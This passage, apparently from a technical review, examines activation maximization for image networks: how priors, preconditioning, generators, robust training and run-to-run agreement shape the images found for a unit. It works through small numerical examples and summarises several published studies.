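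Random shifts, or jitter, suppress fine patterns without adding a penalty to the objective. The search moves the image by a few random pixels before each step, so it maximizes the average activation over many positions. Suppose a first-layer unit receives the original image half the time and a copy shifted by one pixel the other half. Stripes that repeat every two pixels then cancel completely, while stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 99.5% of their effect. Jitter should reduce a channel's total activation only slightly, because a shifted feature excites a neighbouring copy of the same neuron. It weakens patterns tied to the grid of a strided layer much more. For the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, an early image classifier, Mahendran and Vedaldi show that jitter gives larger and crisper structures.

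### Changing the step without moving the maxima

Decay, blurring, penalties and shifts all alter the function that the search maximizes. Preconditioning alters only the steps. Write the image as x = Pz, where P is a fixed matrix, and run the ascent on z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Pᵀ∇h(x), so a step of size η along it changes the image by

x ← x + ηPPᵀ∇h(x).

To first order, the step still raises the activation, by η‖Pᵀ∇h(x)‖². If P is invertible, Pᵀ∇h(x) is zero only where ∇h(x) is zero, and nearby values of z correspond to nearby images. The local maxima are therefore the same images with the same activations, and only the paths to them and their basins of attraction change.

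A two-pixel example shows how much the choice of gradient step matters. If the gradient is (1, −0.8), it is the sum of two parts: a sum component, 0.1 × (1, 1), which brightens both pixels, and a difference component, 0.9 × (1, −1), which brightens one and darkens the other. The difference component is nine times the sum component, so plain ascent mainly adds contrast between neighbours. If we choose P so that PPᵀ leaves the sum component unchanged and multiplies the difference component by 1/100, the step becomes (0.109, 0.091). The sum component is then about eleven times the difference component, so both pixels brighten by nearly the same amount. The activation still rises, but only a fifth as fast per unit of distance as with plain ascent.

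The same change can send a run to another maximum. Let s be the sum component of the image and d the difference component, and let

h = ½(s² + d²) − ¼(s⁴ + d⁴) − s²d².

This activation has four maxima, all of height ¼. Two are even images, with s = ±1 and d = 0, and two are contrast images, with s = 0 and d = ±1. Plain ascent from s = 0.1, d = 0.5 ends at the contrast image d = 1. If d moves 100 times more slowly, s grows to about 0.7 before d has changed much. Then d shrinks and the run ends at the even image s = 1. Slowing d puts this start in a different basin without moving the maxima.

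In *Feature Visualization*, z holds the Fourier components of the image, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical photographs, and a further transformation removes the correlations between colours. If energy in photographs falls as 1/f², where f is the frequency, PPᵀ multiplies the gradient at each frequency by 1/f². For the same gradient, the coarsest wave along a row of an image 224 pixels wide then moves 12,544 times as fast as the finest. The optimizer used, Adam, reduces this ratio because it also adjusts the step for each coordinate of z separately. *Feature Visualization* reports that the resulting images seem much better and develop faster, but cautions that a fair comparison is difficult.

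They also leave open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or leads it to different maxima. Activations kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, so the runs had not converged. The distinction matters less for such runs because each image is a point along the search path, and preconditioning changes that path even when the maxima stay the same.

The starting images also change if the experimenter draws independent noise in z instead of in the pixels, because coarse waves then dominate every start. For a 224 × 224 grey-scale image, the participation ratio, which measures roughly how many directions the starts vary in, is about 180 for noise in z and 50,176 for pixel noise. Agreement between runs started from noise in z would therefore be weaker evidence of a single peak.

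Preconditioning changes where the search stops when the search also limits the length of the image. If the search rescales x after every preconditioned step, it stops where PPᵀ∇h(x), instead of ∇h(x), points along x. For a first-layer unit with filter w, the resulting image points along PPᵀw. In the two-pixel case, the pixels end up nearly equal, and the unit's activation is only 20% of the maximum possible at that length.

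Penalizing z has a similar effect. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) still uses gradient ascent in Fourier coordinates, but adds a small penalty on the squared Fourier coefficients and another on pixel values to darken the background. If it scales its coefficients as *Feature Visualization* does, the first penalty on a wave of a given amplitude is proportional to the square of the wave's frequency. The penalty then favors low frequencies and moves the maxima.

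### Searching only a generator's images

With a generator, the image is also a function of other numbers, x = G(z), but G can produce only some images. Anh Nguyen and colleagues introduced this approach to activation maximization in 2016. A gradient step in z with a small step size η changes the image by approximately ηJJᵀ∇h(x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of G. When z has fewer entries than the image has pixels, JJᵀ is not invertible, and the step has no component in the directions that small changes in z cannot produce.

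In the two-pixel example, if the generator could only produce pairs of equal pixels, the search would follow only the sum component of the gradient. It would stop wherever that component was zero, even if more contrast would raise the activation steeply. The endpoints are maxima among the images the generator can produce, but they may not be maxima of the unit's activation over all images.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

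Fourier preconditioning stopped giving clear pictures in newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that such pictures for a vision transformer had, on average, far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. Preconditioning only slows the growth of high frequencies, so they can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing them in the same direction.

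The MACO method fixes the magnitude of every wave in the image at its average over a set of photographs and searches over the phases alone. Experiments on human vision motivated this choice by showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing all the magnitudes also fixes the image's length, so MACO is a stricter form of the 2009 constraint. For a first-layer unit, the best permitted image combines the filter's phases, which determine where light and dark fall, with the photographs' average magnitudes, which determine how much contrast each scale receives.

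Fel and colleagues made 500 pictures with each method for each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. Depending on the pair of networks, the classifiers assigned 48 to 97% of the MACO pictures and 20 to 64% of the Fourier pictures to the intended class. MACO did better in all 18 comparisons. In another test, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and predicted which would excite the unit more. Those who had seen MACO pictures predicted better than those who had seen Fourier pictures. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen neither.

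The fixed magnitudes were probably not the main reason for the improvement. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise before each step. Fel and colleagues removed these additions one at a time for FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and measured the activation of the class output and FID, a distance between the set of generated images and a set of real photographs.

| Method | Activation | FID |
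|---|---|---|
| MACO without its transparency mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| MACO also without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| MACO also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without random transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Without random changes to the image, the two methods scored about the same, at least for this network. The additions that made the pictures look more like photographs also cut the activation by more than half. Image priors explain how the ascent can end at a recognisable picture, but these results are strong evidence that they do not explain how it reaches high activations.

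### Many resolutions at once

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) build the image from layers of every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. They enlarge the layers to full size, add them, and pass the sum through a smooth function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers simultaneously to raise CLIP's score for how well the image matches a caption, rather than the activation of one unit.

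Building the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions is, by itself, another preconditioner. In a two-pixel image, one layer holds a value shared by both pixels and the other holds a separate value for each. With a step size of 1, the gradient (1, −0.8) changes the shared value by 0.2 and the separate values by 1 and −0.8, so the image changes by (1.2, −0.6). Compared with a step taken directly on the pixels, the sum of the two changes triples from 0.2 to 0.6, while their difference stays at 1.8. With many layers, nearly all of them amplify a broad patch of brightness, but only the finest contribute to a checkerboard. Because the full-size layer can produce any image by itself, the layers neither create nor remove maxima with pixel values strictly between 0 and 1.

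Fort and Whitaker also shift the image by up to 56 pixels and add noise, which does change the objective. They illustrate the contribution of each part with three pictures. In the first, direct ascent on pixels gives noise. In the second, random changes and an average over three CLIP networks add some structure. In the third, the layers make the picture coherent. They report that neither the layers nor the random changes suffice alone, but give no measurements for this comparison. They also say they lack a complete theory of why the layers work so well. The two-pixel arithmetic explains a preference for coarse patterns, but not why those patterns form a volcano when the caption mentions one.

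### Stronger priors at the same activation

If the prior selects among images that activate a unit about equally, changing only the prior should change how recognisable the picture is. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this on DINOv3, a recent image network. The units are features that a model related to the sparse autoencoder extracts from one layer. The paper compares MACO with a new method that uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. At each step, the method also moves the picture slightly along the gradient of the feature's activation.

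Zhou and colleagues tuned both MACO and the diffusion method to reach roughly the activation of the best photographs. Over 100 randomly chosen features, the average activation was 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for the diffusion method. Four people who did not know which method had made the pictures rated how clearly each set showed a common meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. MACO averaged 1.92 and the diffusion method 2.92, so the stronger prior gave much more recognisable pictures at nearly equal activation. They acknowledge that such a prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network.

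An image found with a penalty reflects both the unit and the penalty. Maximizing h(x) − λR(x), where h is the unit's activation, R is the penalty and λ is its weight, means finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(h(x))exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as an assumption about which images are common, so a smoothness penalty yields smooth pictures even for units that detect something rough.

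*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with matching to real images. It adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for chosen photographs of a class, or for image patches that strongly excite an inner unit. Across five networks, CLIP classified 56 to 68% of the resulting pictures correctly, compared with 65 to 71% of real photographs and 4 to 18% of MACO pictures.

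These MACO figures are far below the transfer rates Fel and colleagues report, although the two studies used different networks and judges. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, even the network under study assigned only 9 to 66% of its MACO pictures to the intended class. For many pictures, therefore, another class output was higher than the one the search was maximizing.

### Whether the object comes from the network

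Defenders of activation maximization can reply that a weak prior contains no object. Blurring, for example, contains no information about frogs, so if blurring and a "tree frog" unit together produce a frog, the frog must come from the network. One can judge this reply for any prior by asking what the search would produce if the unit's gradient were always zero.

| Addition to the search | Effect on the maxima | Result without the unit's gradient |
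|---|---|---|
| Decay, blurring, total variation | Moves them | Even grey |
| Random shifts | Moves them by averaging over positions | The starting noise |
| Invertible preconditioning, layers of many sizes | None by itself | The starting image |
| Fixed magnitudes | Restricts the search to one spectrum | A cloudy texture |
| Generator or diffusion model | Restricts or replaces them | A realistic picture |
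| Matching chosen photographs | Replaces them | A picture resembling the photographs |

The reply holds for the first four rows. Some of these priors use the average magnitudes or colour correlations of photographs, but these statistics do not specify any particular object. The reply fails for the last two rows. A generator can supply fur, eyes and a background that the unit ignores. The failure is clearest in the basic form of *VITAL* for class outputs, which compares only layers below the output. The weights that define the class unit therefore do not affect the picture, which would show the class even if those weights were random.

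*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the reply. It applies a successor to Fort and Whitaker's method to Gemma 3, a model that processes both text and images. The researchers took the activations a word such as "Jupiter" produces in a given layer and searched for an image that produces similar activations there. They did this for more than 100 words in seven layers, starting each search from plain grey, then asked GPT-5, an independent model, what each image showed.

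When GPT-5 also received the category as a hint, it recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons from the first layer, but almost none of the famous people. In layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply for nearly every category. A second model, InternVL 3, was tested only on animals and showed no such fall. The prior contained no animals in any of these runs, so the animals GPT-5 recognised cannot have come from it.

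However, the prior may have helped in other ways. The search gives extra weight to the middle of the image to encourage a single central object. Wybitul and colleagues also used different settings for different layers. They warn that people would not easily recognise many of the images that GPT-5 recognised, and that some images contained written words instead of the object.

Even when the object in the picture comes from the network, the prior affects which of the unit's many strong stimuli appears, including which facet. The strongest evidence that the object comes from the network would be a clear picture made without a prior, and networks trained to resist adversarial changes come close to producing one. For ordinary networks, a useful control is to run the same search with the same prior on a network with random weights, where any object in the picture could come only from the prior.

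## What training adds to the network's structure

The best image for a first-layer unit with random weights is noise, but some untrained units in convolutional networks respond most strongly to a clean grating, so not every clear pattern comes from training.

### A grating from random weights

In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues fed the outputs of one layer of random convolutional filters to a simple classifier, which recognised 53% of a set of object photographs. Training the filters raised this to only 54.2%. They also used gradient search to find the images that most activated such random units. These were often waves whose exact position hardly affected the activation. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues proved why this happens for one kind of unit.

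The unit applies a single k × k filter f at every position in an n × n region, squares the results and adds them up. The image has length 1, and the filter wraps around at the edges of the region. Then the image that activates the unit most is a wave of parallel light and dark bars, with the spacing and orientation of the strongest Fourier component of f. This holds for any filter, random or learned, unless its strongest component is the constant one, which makes the best image a uniform grey.

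This is because a filter can change the strength and position of a wave but not its frequency. The activation is therefore the average of the filter's squared strength at each frequency, weighted by the share of the image's energy at that frequency. It is highest when all the energy is at the filter's strongest frequency. For example, on a row of eight pixels, the filter (2, −1, −2, 1) gives activations of 4.3, 20 and 15.7 for waves with one, two and three cycles across the row. An equal mix of the two- and three-cycle waves gives 17.8, and even using the filter itself as the image, scaled to length 1, gives only 16.6.

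Ascent easily finds the wave because the activation is quadratic and has no poor local maxima. In the eight-pixel example, 20 steps of size 0.05 increase the two-cycle wave about 23 times as much as the next fastest-growing component. As in the model of a complex cell, the starting point determines the positions of the bars.

Most networks apply a filter only where it fits entirely inside the region. Saxe and colleagues prove that, even then, some wave gives an activation within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the maximum. This guarantee is useful only for large regions. For a 6 × 6 filter on a 20 × 20 region, the sizes in their illustrations, the bound allows a shortfall of 43.2‖f‖², but no image of length 1 can give an activation above 36‖f‖².

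The grating depends on using the same filter everywhere. If each position had its own random filter, the activation would still be quadratic and ascent would still succeed, but the best image would be noise. Erhan and colleagues used networks without shared filters in 2009, so filter sharing cannot explain the gratings they found. In a convolutional network, however, a grating alone does not show that a unit has learned anything.

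### Untrained networks with many layers

The proof covers one layer of filters, and random filters become less useful as layers are added. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) measured how well a network classified photographs when its first few layers kept their random weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. The paper notes that other layer sizes or initial weights might do much better. The test measures how much useful information reaches the classifier, but a unit that is useless for classification could still be easy to maximize.

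Some units deep in an untrained network respond more to one kind of photograph than to others. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, tested on pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. But a unit can respond more to faces than to the other five categories and still respond far more to some pattern of noise, so we can't infer where gradient ascent would end from the unit's best input among a few hundred photographs.

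*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) ran activation maximization on an untrained deep network, a ResNet-50 with its default random weights, and then on a ResNet-50 trained without labels on 1.3 million synthetic images of overlapping shapes. Each search started from noise and maximized one or two units at a time, to produce images for training other networks. The paper used units from the layer just before the classifier because they gave more image-like results than units in shallower layers. Comparing the activations reached and the agreement between runs in these two networks would make a good control for activation maximization.

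Success at a related task, feature inversion, is weaker evidence. Feature inversion starts from white noise and searches for an image that produces the same activations as a chosen photograph. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) considers whether such visualizations need a trained network, and suggests that untrained ones might offer a quick way to compare architectures. But inversion only requires the network to preserve information about the photograph, whereas activation maximization has no photograph to recover. Even a single layer that multiplies the image by an invertible random matrix preserves all of that information, so matching the layer's outputs would recover the photograph exactly.

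So far there is little reason to expect more than simple textures from an untrained network, however easily ascent raises its activations.

### The same ascent on two trained networks

Plain gradient ascent on an ordinarily trained classifier usually produces speckle instead of a recognisable image. Adversarial training changes this. For each training image, it searches for the small change, of length at most ε, that most increases the network's error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image instead of the original. Researchers call networks that resist such changes robust.

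Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared a robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary one in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They trained both on photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, with the same number of passes through the data and the same learning rates. For the robust network they set ε to 3, which for a 224 × 224 colour image is a typical change of about 2 grey levels out of 255 per colour value. The ordinary network classified 98% of test images correctly without an attack and 5% after an attack of this size. The robust network classified 92% correctly without an attack and 82% after one.

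They then maximized units in the layer before the classifier, starting from noise or from randomly chosen photographs. Each run took 200 plain gradient steps, with no smoothing, random shifts or other image prior. They limited the distance from the starting image to 1,000, but two images of this size with values between 0 and 1 are at most 388 apart, so the limit had no effect in that range.

In the ordinary network, the search easily found images with a high activation, but they looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. In the robust network, the same search produced patterns that people could recognise, and for each unit it produced the same concept from different starting images. These patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so they were not merely a product of the search. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the comparison on the full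 ImageNet collection and got nearly identical results.

This is strong evidence that easy ascent and recognisable images have different causes. The two networks had the same layers and learned from the same photographs, and ascent succeeded in both. If easy ascent made the images recognisable, the ordinary network should have produced recognisable images too. The evidence on activation is less precise, because Engstrom and colleagues describe the activations only in words and do not say how close either network came to its maximum.

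The robust network gave better pictures, but in one respect it was harder to search. Engstrom and colleagues changed one photograph until its representation, the full set of activations in the layer before the classifier, matched that of another. In the ordinary network, small changes to the first photograph were enough. In the robust network, they got a close match only when they allowed changes much longer than the length of 3 used in training.

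A linear classifier with two features shows how both results can occur. Suppose a coarse feature averages 3 in one class and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 3. A fine feature, such as faint speckle, averages 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best ordinary classifier gives the fine feature 150 times the weight of the coarse one. It makes almost no mistakes, but changing the input by a distance of 1 can make it wrong nearly every time.

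The classifier that best withstands changes of that length gives the fine feature 0.58 times the weight of the coarse one. It classifies 86% of images correctly, and 76% after the worst such change. Both classifiers are linear, so ascent on either finds the image of a given length that activates it most, from almost any start. That image is almost pure speckle for the ordinary classifier and mostly the coarse pattern for the robust one.

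Gradient steps that raise a robustly trained classifier's score for a chosen class can also produce varied, realistic images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, measured such images with the inception score, which rewards images that another network classifies confidently and that cover many classes. On ImageNet, their images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. Their FID, where lower is better, was much worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the inception score may overstate their quality.

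Santurkar and colleagues started these runs from samples of a Gaussian distribution rather than from white noise. They fitted one Gaussian to each class's training photographs, at a quarter of the full resolution, and enlarged the samples. Each run could move a distance of at most 40 from its start, while two images of independent uniform noise are about 158 apart. Some of the colour and coarse layout may therefore come from the starting image. The experiment by Engstrom and colleagues is better evidence about random starts, even though its pictures are simpler.

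One failure also suggests that the pictures reflect what the network learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and used its gradient to turn zebras into horses. In one version, which limited the largest change to any single pixel, the network had apparently learned to associate "horse" with blue sky, and the zebras did not turn into horses as intended. A realistic image generator might have hidden this association by producing a horse anyway.

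Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior on the features a network learns. On this view, training, rather than the search, imposes the preference for human-like features. The search can then produce a picture without an image prior, but that picture shows what a unit of the robust network detects, not what a unit of an ordinary network detects.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

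An ordinary classifier's gradient can contain much that its task does not require. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide images towards a class, cites Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who showed that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

Adding the same function g(x) to every class output leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between outputs, but it changes the gradient of each output by ∇g(x). Gradient ascent on one class output may then mostly increase g, which is unrelated to the class. Adversarial training does not rule out such a g, because its loss also depends only on the probabilities.

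The second way involves directions in which the training images never vary. Suppose that v·x = 0 for every training image x. Adding any multiple of v to the weights of a linear classifier leaves its outputs on those images unchanged but changes its gradient at every input. Ordinary gradient descent never removes the weights' initial component along v, because each update is a combination of training images. If images with 3,072 values varied in only 128 directions, about 96% of the squared length of the initial random weights would lie outside those directions and remain after training. Activation maximization would add this leftover noise to the picture. Adversarial training penalizes it, since a small change to the image along v would alter the output.

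Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) develop a similar idea for deep networks in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* A gradient is perceptually aligned if people can see meaningful features in it. Srinivas et al. assume that photographs lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than a photograph has pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph stay on this surface, while changes at right angles to it leave the surface. A network has off-manifold robustness if leaving the surface affects its output less than moving along the surface does.

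Their first theorem connects this property to the gradient. Let u be a small random change with independent Gaussian entries, and let u_off be the part of u that leaves the manifold. The output changes by about ∇f·u, so

E(∇f·u_off)² / E(∇f·u)² = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

where E is the average over u and ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. If leaving the manifold accounts for only a small share of the network's sensitivity, only a small share of the gradient points that way. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition. It does not explain why training would produce such a network.

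The second theorem describes an ideal classifier, one that knows the true distribution of images in each class. For class y its gradient is

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x)∇log p(x | j).

Each term on the right points along the manifold, so their combination does too. Components unrelated to the class also cancel. Suppose the gradients for cats and dogs are c + b and d + b, where b comes from a background equally common in both classes. If the ideal classifier gives "cat" probability p, its gradient for that class is (1 − p)(c − d), which does not contain b. The gradient therefore highlights what distinguishes a cat from a dog, which may be why it makes sense to people.

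In practice, robust training treats all directions alike, so its preference for the manifold needs an explanation. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network must stay sensitive to some changes along the manifold to classify photographs. They argue that sensitivity to changes off the manifold doesn't help with this task, so training can reduce it with little effect on classification. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof and rely on experiments instead.

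The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness, using adversarial training, penalties on large gradients, or noise added to the images. They used an autoencoder to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image, then measured how much random changes along these directions, and at right angles to them, altered the network's output. They also used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, to compare the network's gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the score ∇log p(x | y), the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class.

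With little regularization, off-manifold changes affected the output more than on-manifold ones. As the networks became more robust, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients came to resemble the score. With even more regularization, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients looked less meaningful. The gradients improved and then worsened in this way with all three training methods plotted for CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for the paper's account, because if robustness alone made gradients meaningful, the most robust networks should have had the most meaningful gradients.

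But a network can become less sensitive off the manifold than along it and still have most of its gradient off the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 2,944 directions lie outside the estimated 128 along the manifold. If a network were equally sensitive to random changes of the same length in both sets of directions, 96% of its gradient's squared length would lie off the manifold. For that share to fall to half, the typical response to an on-manifold change would have to be about 4.8 times the response to an off-manifold change of the same length.

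The measurements also concern gradients at real photographs, while activation maximization starts from noise, far from any photograph. Neither theorem covers the gradient there. Engstrom and colleagues did get recognisable patterns from noise, and they remark that training against small changes affected the network even far from its training images. It is still unclear why the benefit extends so far.

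This account may help explain the clear patterns that Erhan and colleagues found in 2009. The black and white pixels they added when training their denoising autoencoders mostly moved an image off the manifold. To repair the damage, the units had to become less sensitive to such changes, much like those in the networks that Srinivas and colleagues trained with noise. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the deep belief networks also gave clear patterns and were trained without damaged images.

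### How much robustness is enough

Robust training produces recognisable images for only some classes. Salvatore and colleagues extended their experiments to 18 networks of varying robustness. In more robust networks, the images classified with high confidence varied in fewer directions, and a typical image lay further from them. Even in the most robust networks, these images varied in far more directions than photographs of a class do. They began to match what people see only for the few classes whose images varied in the fewest directions.

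Using the same 90% confidence threshold for every network makes the comparison somewhat uneven. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically assign only 60 to 70% confidence to test photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often assign 95% or more. For a robust network, the threshold is therefore higher than its confidence in a typical photograph, so the ascent has to travel further and replace more of the starting noise. This would lower the measured dimension even if the final image were no more recognisable. Comparing images after the same distance travelled, or at the confidence each network assigns to photographs, would show how much of the drop comes from better features.

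## Evidence on whether different starts reach the same height and the same pattern

If the single-peak explanation is right, runs from different random images should agree in both height (the activation reached) and pattern. The many-maxima explanation requires them to agree only in height. If the ascent often stops at poor maxima, even the heights should differ. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues compared the results of nine random starts per unit by eye. Later studies used larger networks, up to 1,000 runs per unit and numerical measures, but most carefully measured only the height or only the pattern.

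### Comparing two pictures

A simple way to compare two pictures is to subtract each one's average grey, divide each result by its length and take their dot product. This gives the correlation r, which is 1 for identical pictures, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for photographic negatives. For two pictures with average zero and length ρ, the squared distance between them is 2ρ²(1 − r).

This measure fails when the same shape appears in another place, as with the two gratings of the complex-cell model, for which r = 0. The usual remedy is to slide one picture over the other and keep the best match:

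r*(x, y) = the largest value of r(x, Tₛy) over all shifts s,

where Tₛ moves a picture by the shift s.

Whether a shift should count as a difference depends on the unit. Moving a shape hardly changes a channel's activation, so r* is the right measure for channels. A single neuron responds to one part of the image, so both r and r* matter. A low r with a high r* means the runs found one shape in several places. If both are low, the runs found different shapes, or the same shape rotated or resized, which sliding cannot correct.

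Keeping the best of many shifts also raises the score by chance. For two 10 × 10 pictures of independent noise, r is typically about 0.1 in size at any one shift, but the best of 100 shifts gives about 0.25. Smooth pictures contain fewer independent values, so they match more closely by chance. A fair baseline applies the same calculation to pairs of pictures from different units.

### Ten starts within a generator's images

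*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, a search for the preferred images of neurons in living brains. Nobody can compute an input gradient for such a neuron, so XDream improves images by trial and error. A generator turns a code, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. Each round tests 20 codes, and the more a code's image excites the unit, the more likely that code is to become a parent of the next 20. Each new code takes about half of its numbers from each of two parents, and XDream then adds random changes to half of them. A full search takes 500 rounds, or 10,000 images.

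Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search for units in CaffeNet, an artificial network, from ten random sets of starting codes. The standard deviation of the final activation was less than 10% of its value. In their examples for three output units, the final images differed pixel by pixel but had the same colours and shapes.

This is good evidence that random starts reach similar heights, but not that they reach the global maximum. Xiao and Kreiman also started the search from the 20 photographs that activated a unit most, the 20 that activated it least, and 20 from the middle of the ranking. In the second convolutional layer, the choice made no difference. In progressively higher layers, starting from photographs that activated the unit more led to somewhat higher final activations. They conclude that the search probably came closer to the global maximum in early layers than in late ones.

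They also found that searches from poor photographs improved on their starting level at least as much as the others did. They take this as a sign that poor starts do not trap the search. But a search that starts lower has more room to improve, so it can gain as much as another and still finish below it.

These runs can find only maxima among the images the generator can produce. In a control experiment, Xiao and Kreiman searched over raw pixels instead. This worked as well as searching with the generator for the second convolutional layer but poorly for most other layers. The failure doesn't prove that poor maxima are more common in those layers, because trial and error also becomes much less efficient with more values to adjust.

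With real neurons, too, success depends on the generator, so a smooth climb is partly a property of the space being searched. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, counted a search as successful if the neuron's activity rose significantly above its starting level. By their stricter test, 74.0% of searches succeeded with a generator from the family that XDream uses, compared with 55.2% with BigGAN. By a more lenient test, the rates were 75.3% and 67.5%.

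### Whether ReLUs hold the ascent back

Linse and colleagues argue that activation maximization is much harder in modern networks than it was in 2009, and they attribute this to the ReLU. They identify three problems.

The first is sparse gradients, which occur because the ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs. If the activation is the sum of the ReLUs of all pixels, a pixel that starts at −0.5 never changes, although turning it white would raise the activation.

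The second problem is uneven speed. With a leaky ReLU of slope 0.1, the same pixel does move, but at a tenth of the speed of a positive one. If a pixel needs 50 steps to go from 0.5 to 1, one that starts at −0.5 needs 500 steps to reach zero and another 100 to reach 1. Slopes multiply across layers, so a signal that passes through three such units on their negative side shrinks to a thousandth of its size. The third problem is local maxima, as in the pixel function that leaves some pixels black.

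Their remedy, ProxyGrad, computes the activation with ordinary ReLUs but changes the backward pass. Where a ReLU's input is negative, the algorithm multiplies the gradient by a small positive slope instead of zero. The resulting direction is no longer the true gradient, so a step along it can lower the activation, which lets the search leave a local maximum. In the pixel function, any backward slope above 0.2 pushes a black pixel towards white, and the pixel's contribution falls from 0.10 to 0 before it climbs to 0.98.

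Linse and colleagues tested ProxyGrad on the class outputs of ResNet18, a network trained on ImageNet. Each run started from Gaussian noise on a grey background and took steps of a fixed length. In some runs they also blurred and slightly rotated the image after each step. The approximate mean activations were:

| Steps | Blur and rotation | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 40 | 50 |
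| 10 | Yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | No | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Yes | 100 | 130 |

Without blur and rotation, ProxyGrad's lead shrinks from 25% to 10% as the runs get longer. We would expect this if the ordinary gradient were only slower, although the absolute gap grows from 10 to 30. With blur and rotation, the lead stays at about 30%, which looks more like the ordinary gradient getting trapped at poor maxima but could also happen without trapping. Blur and rotation undo part of every step, so a run levels off when each step gains only as much as they undo. A method that gains more per step would therefore level off higher even if neither method got trapped.

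ProxyGrad may also have reached higher activations than the ordinary runs because the step length was fixed. Each step had length 25, so 500 steps could cover a distance of 12,500, while two images of this size with pixel values between −1 and 1 are at most 776 apart. The ordinary runs therefore did not fall short for lack of distance. However, steps that never shrink repeatedly overshoot a peak, and a steadier direction can then hold a higher activation on the same peak. Linse and colleagues describe ProxyGrad's direction as more stable.

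Shrinking the steps until the ordinary run's activation stops rising would show whether the run is trapped well below 330 or only slow to reach it. Linse and colleagues ran some searches for 2,500 steps but show only the pictures from them. They also report mean activations without the spread between starts, so we cannot tell whether some starts do much worse than others. The experiment shows that ordinary ascent had not reached the highest possible activation after 500 steps, but it is weak evidence of trapping. Even if trapping caused the whole gap, the ordinary runs without blur and rotation reached about 91% of ProxyGrad's activation.

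The altered gradient can also change the pattern. With a backward slope of 0.3, well above the useful range, ProxyGrad produced a kind of animal face for the class "poncho". Linse and colleagues suspect that a part of the network devoted to faces dominates the gradient at such slopes.

### How one picture can win on a nearly flat ridge

Cadena and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain how agreement between runs can mislead. They simulated a complex cell by pooling several simple cells, which each respond to bars in one exact position. The pooled cells were slightly uneven, so one position of the bars gave the highest response, but every position gave at least 80% of it. Four of six runs from white noise ended at the image that gave the highest response. An experimenter who saw only these four runs would conclude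 that the cell detects bars in one place.

A small calculation shows that the result also depends on how long the search runs. Let the image have length 1, let r be the length of the part of it that consists of the preferred bars, and let φ be the angle by which their phase differs from the best one. Suppose the activation is

h = r²(0.9 + 0.1 cos φ).

Time here is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. From a typical noise image of 784 pixels, ascent takes about 3 units of time to make the bars ten times as strong as the remaining noise. By then, only 22% of runs are within 30 degrees of the best phase. After 24 units the share is 80%, yet the average activation has risen only from 0.91 to 0.98. The same unit would therefore appear to have many preferred images if the runs were short, but only one if they were long.

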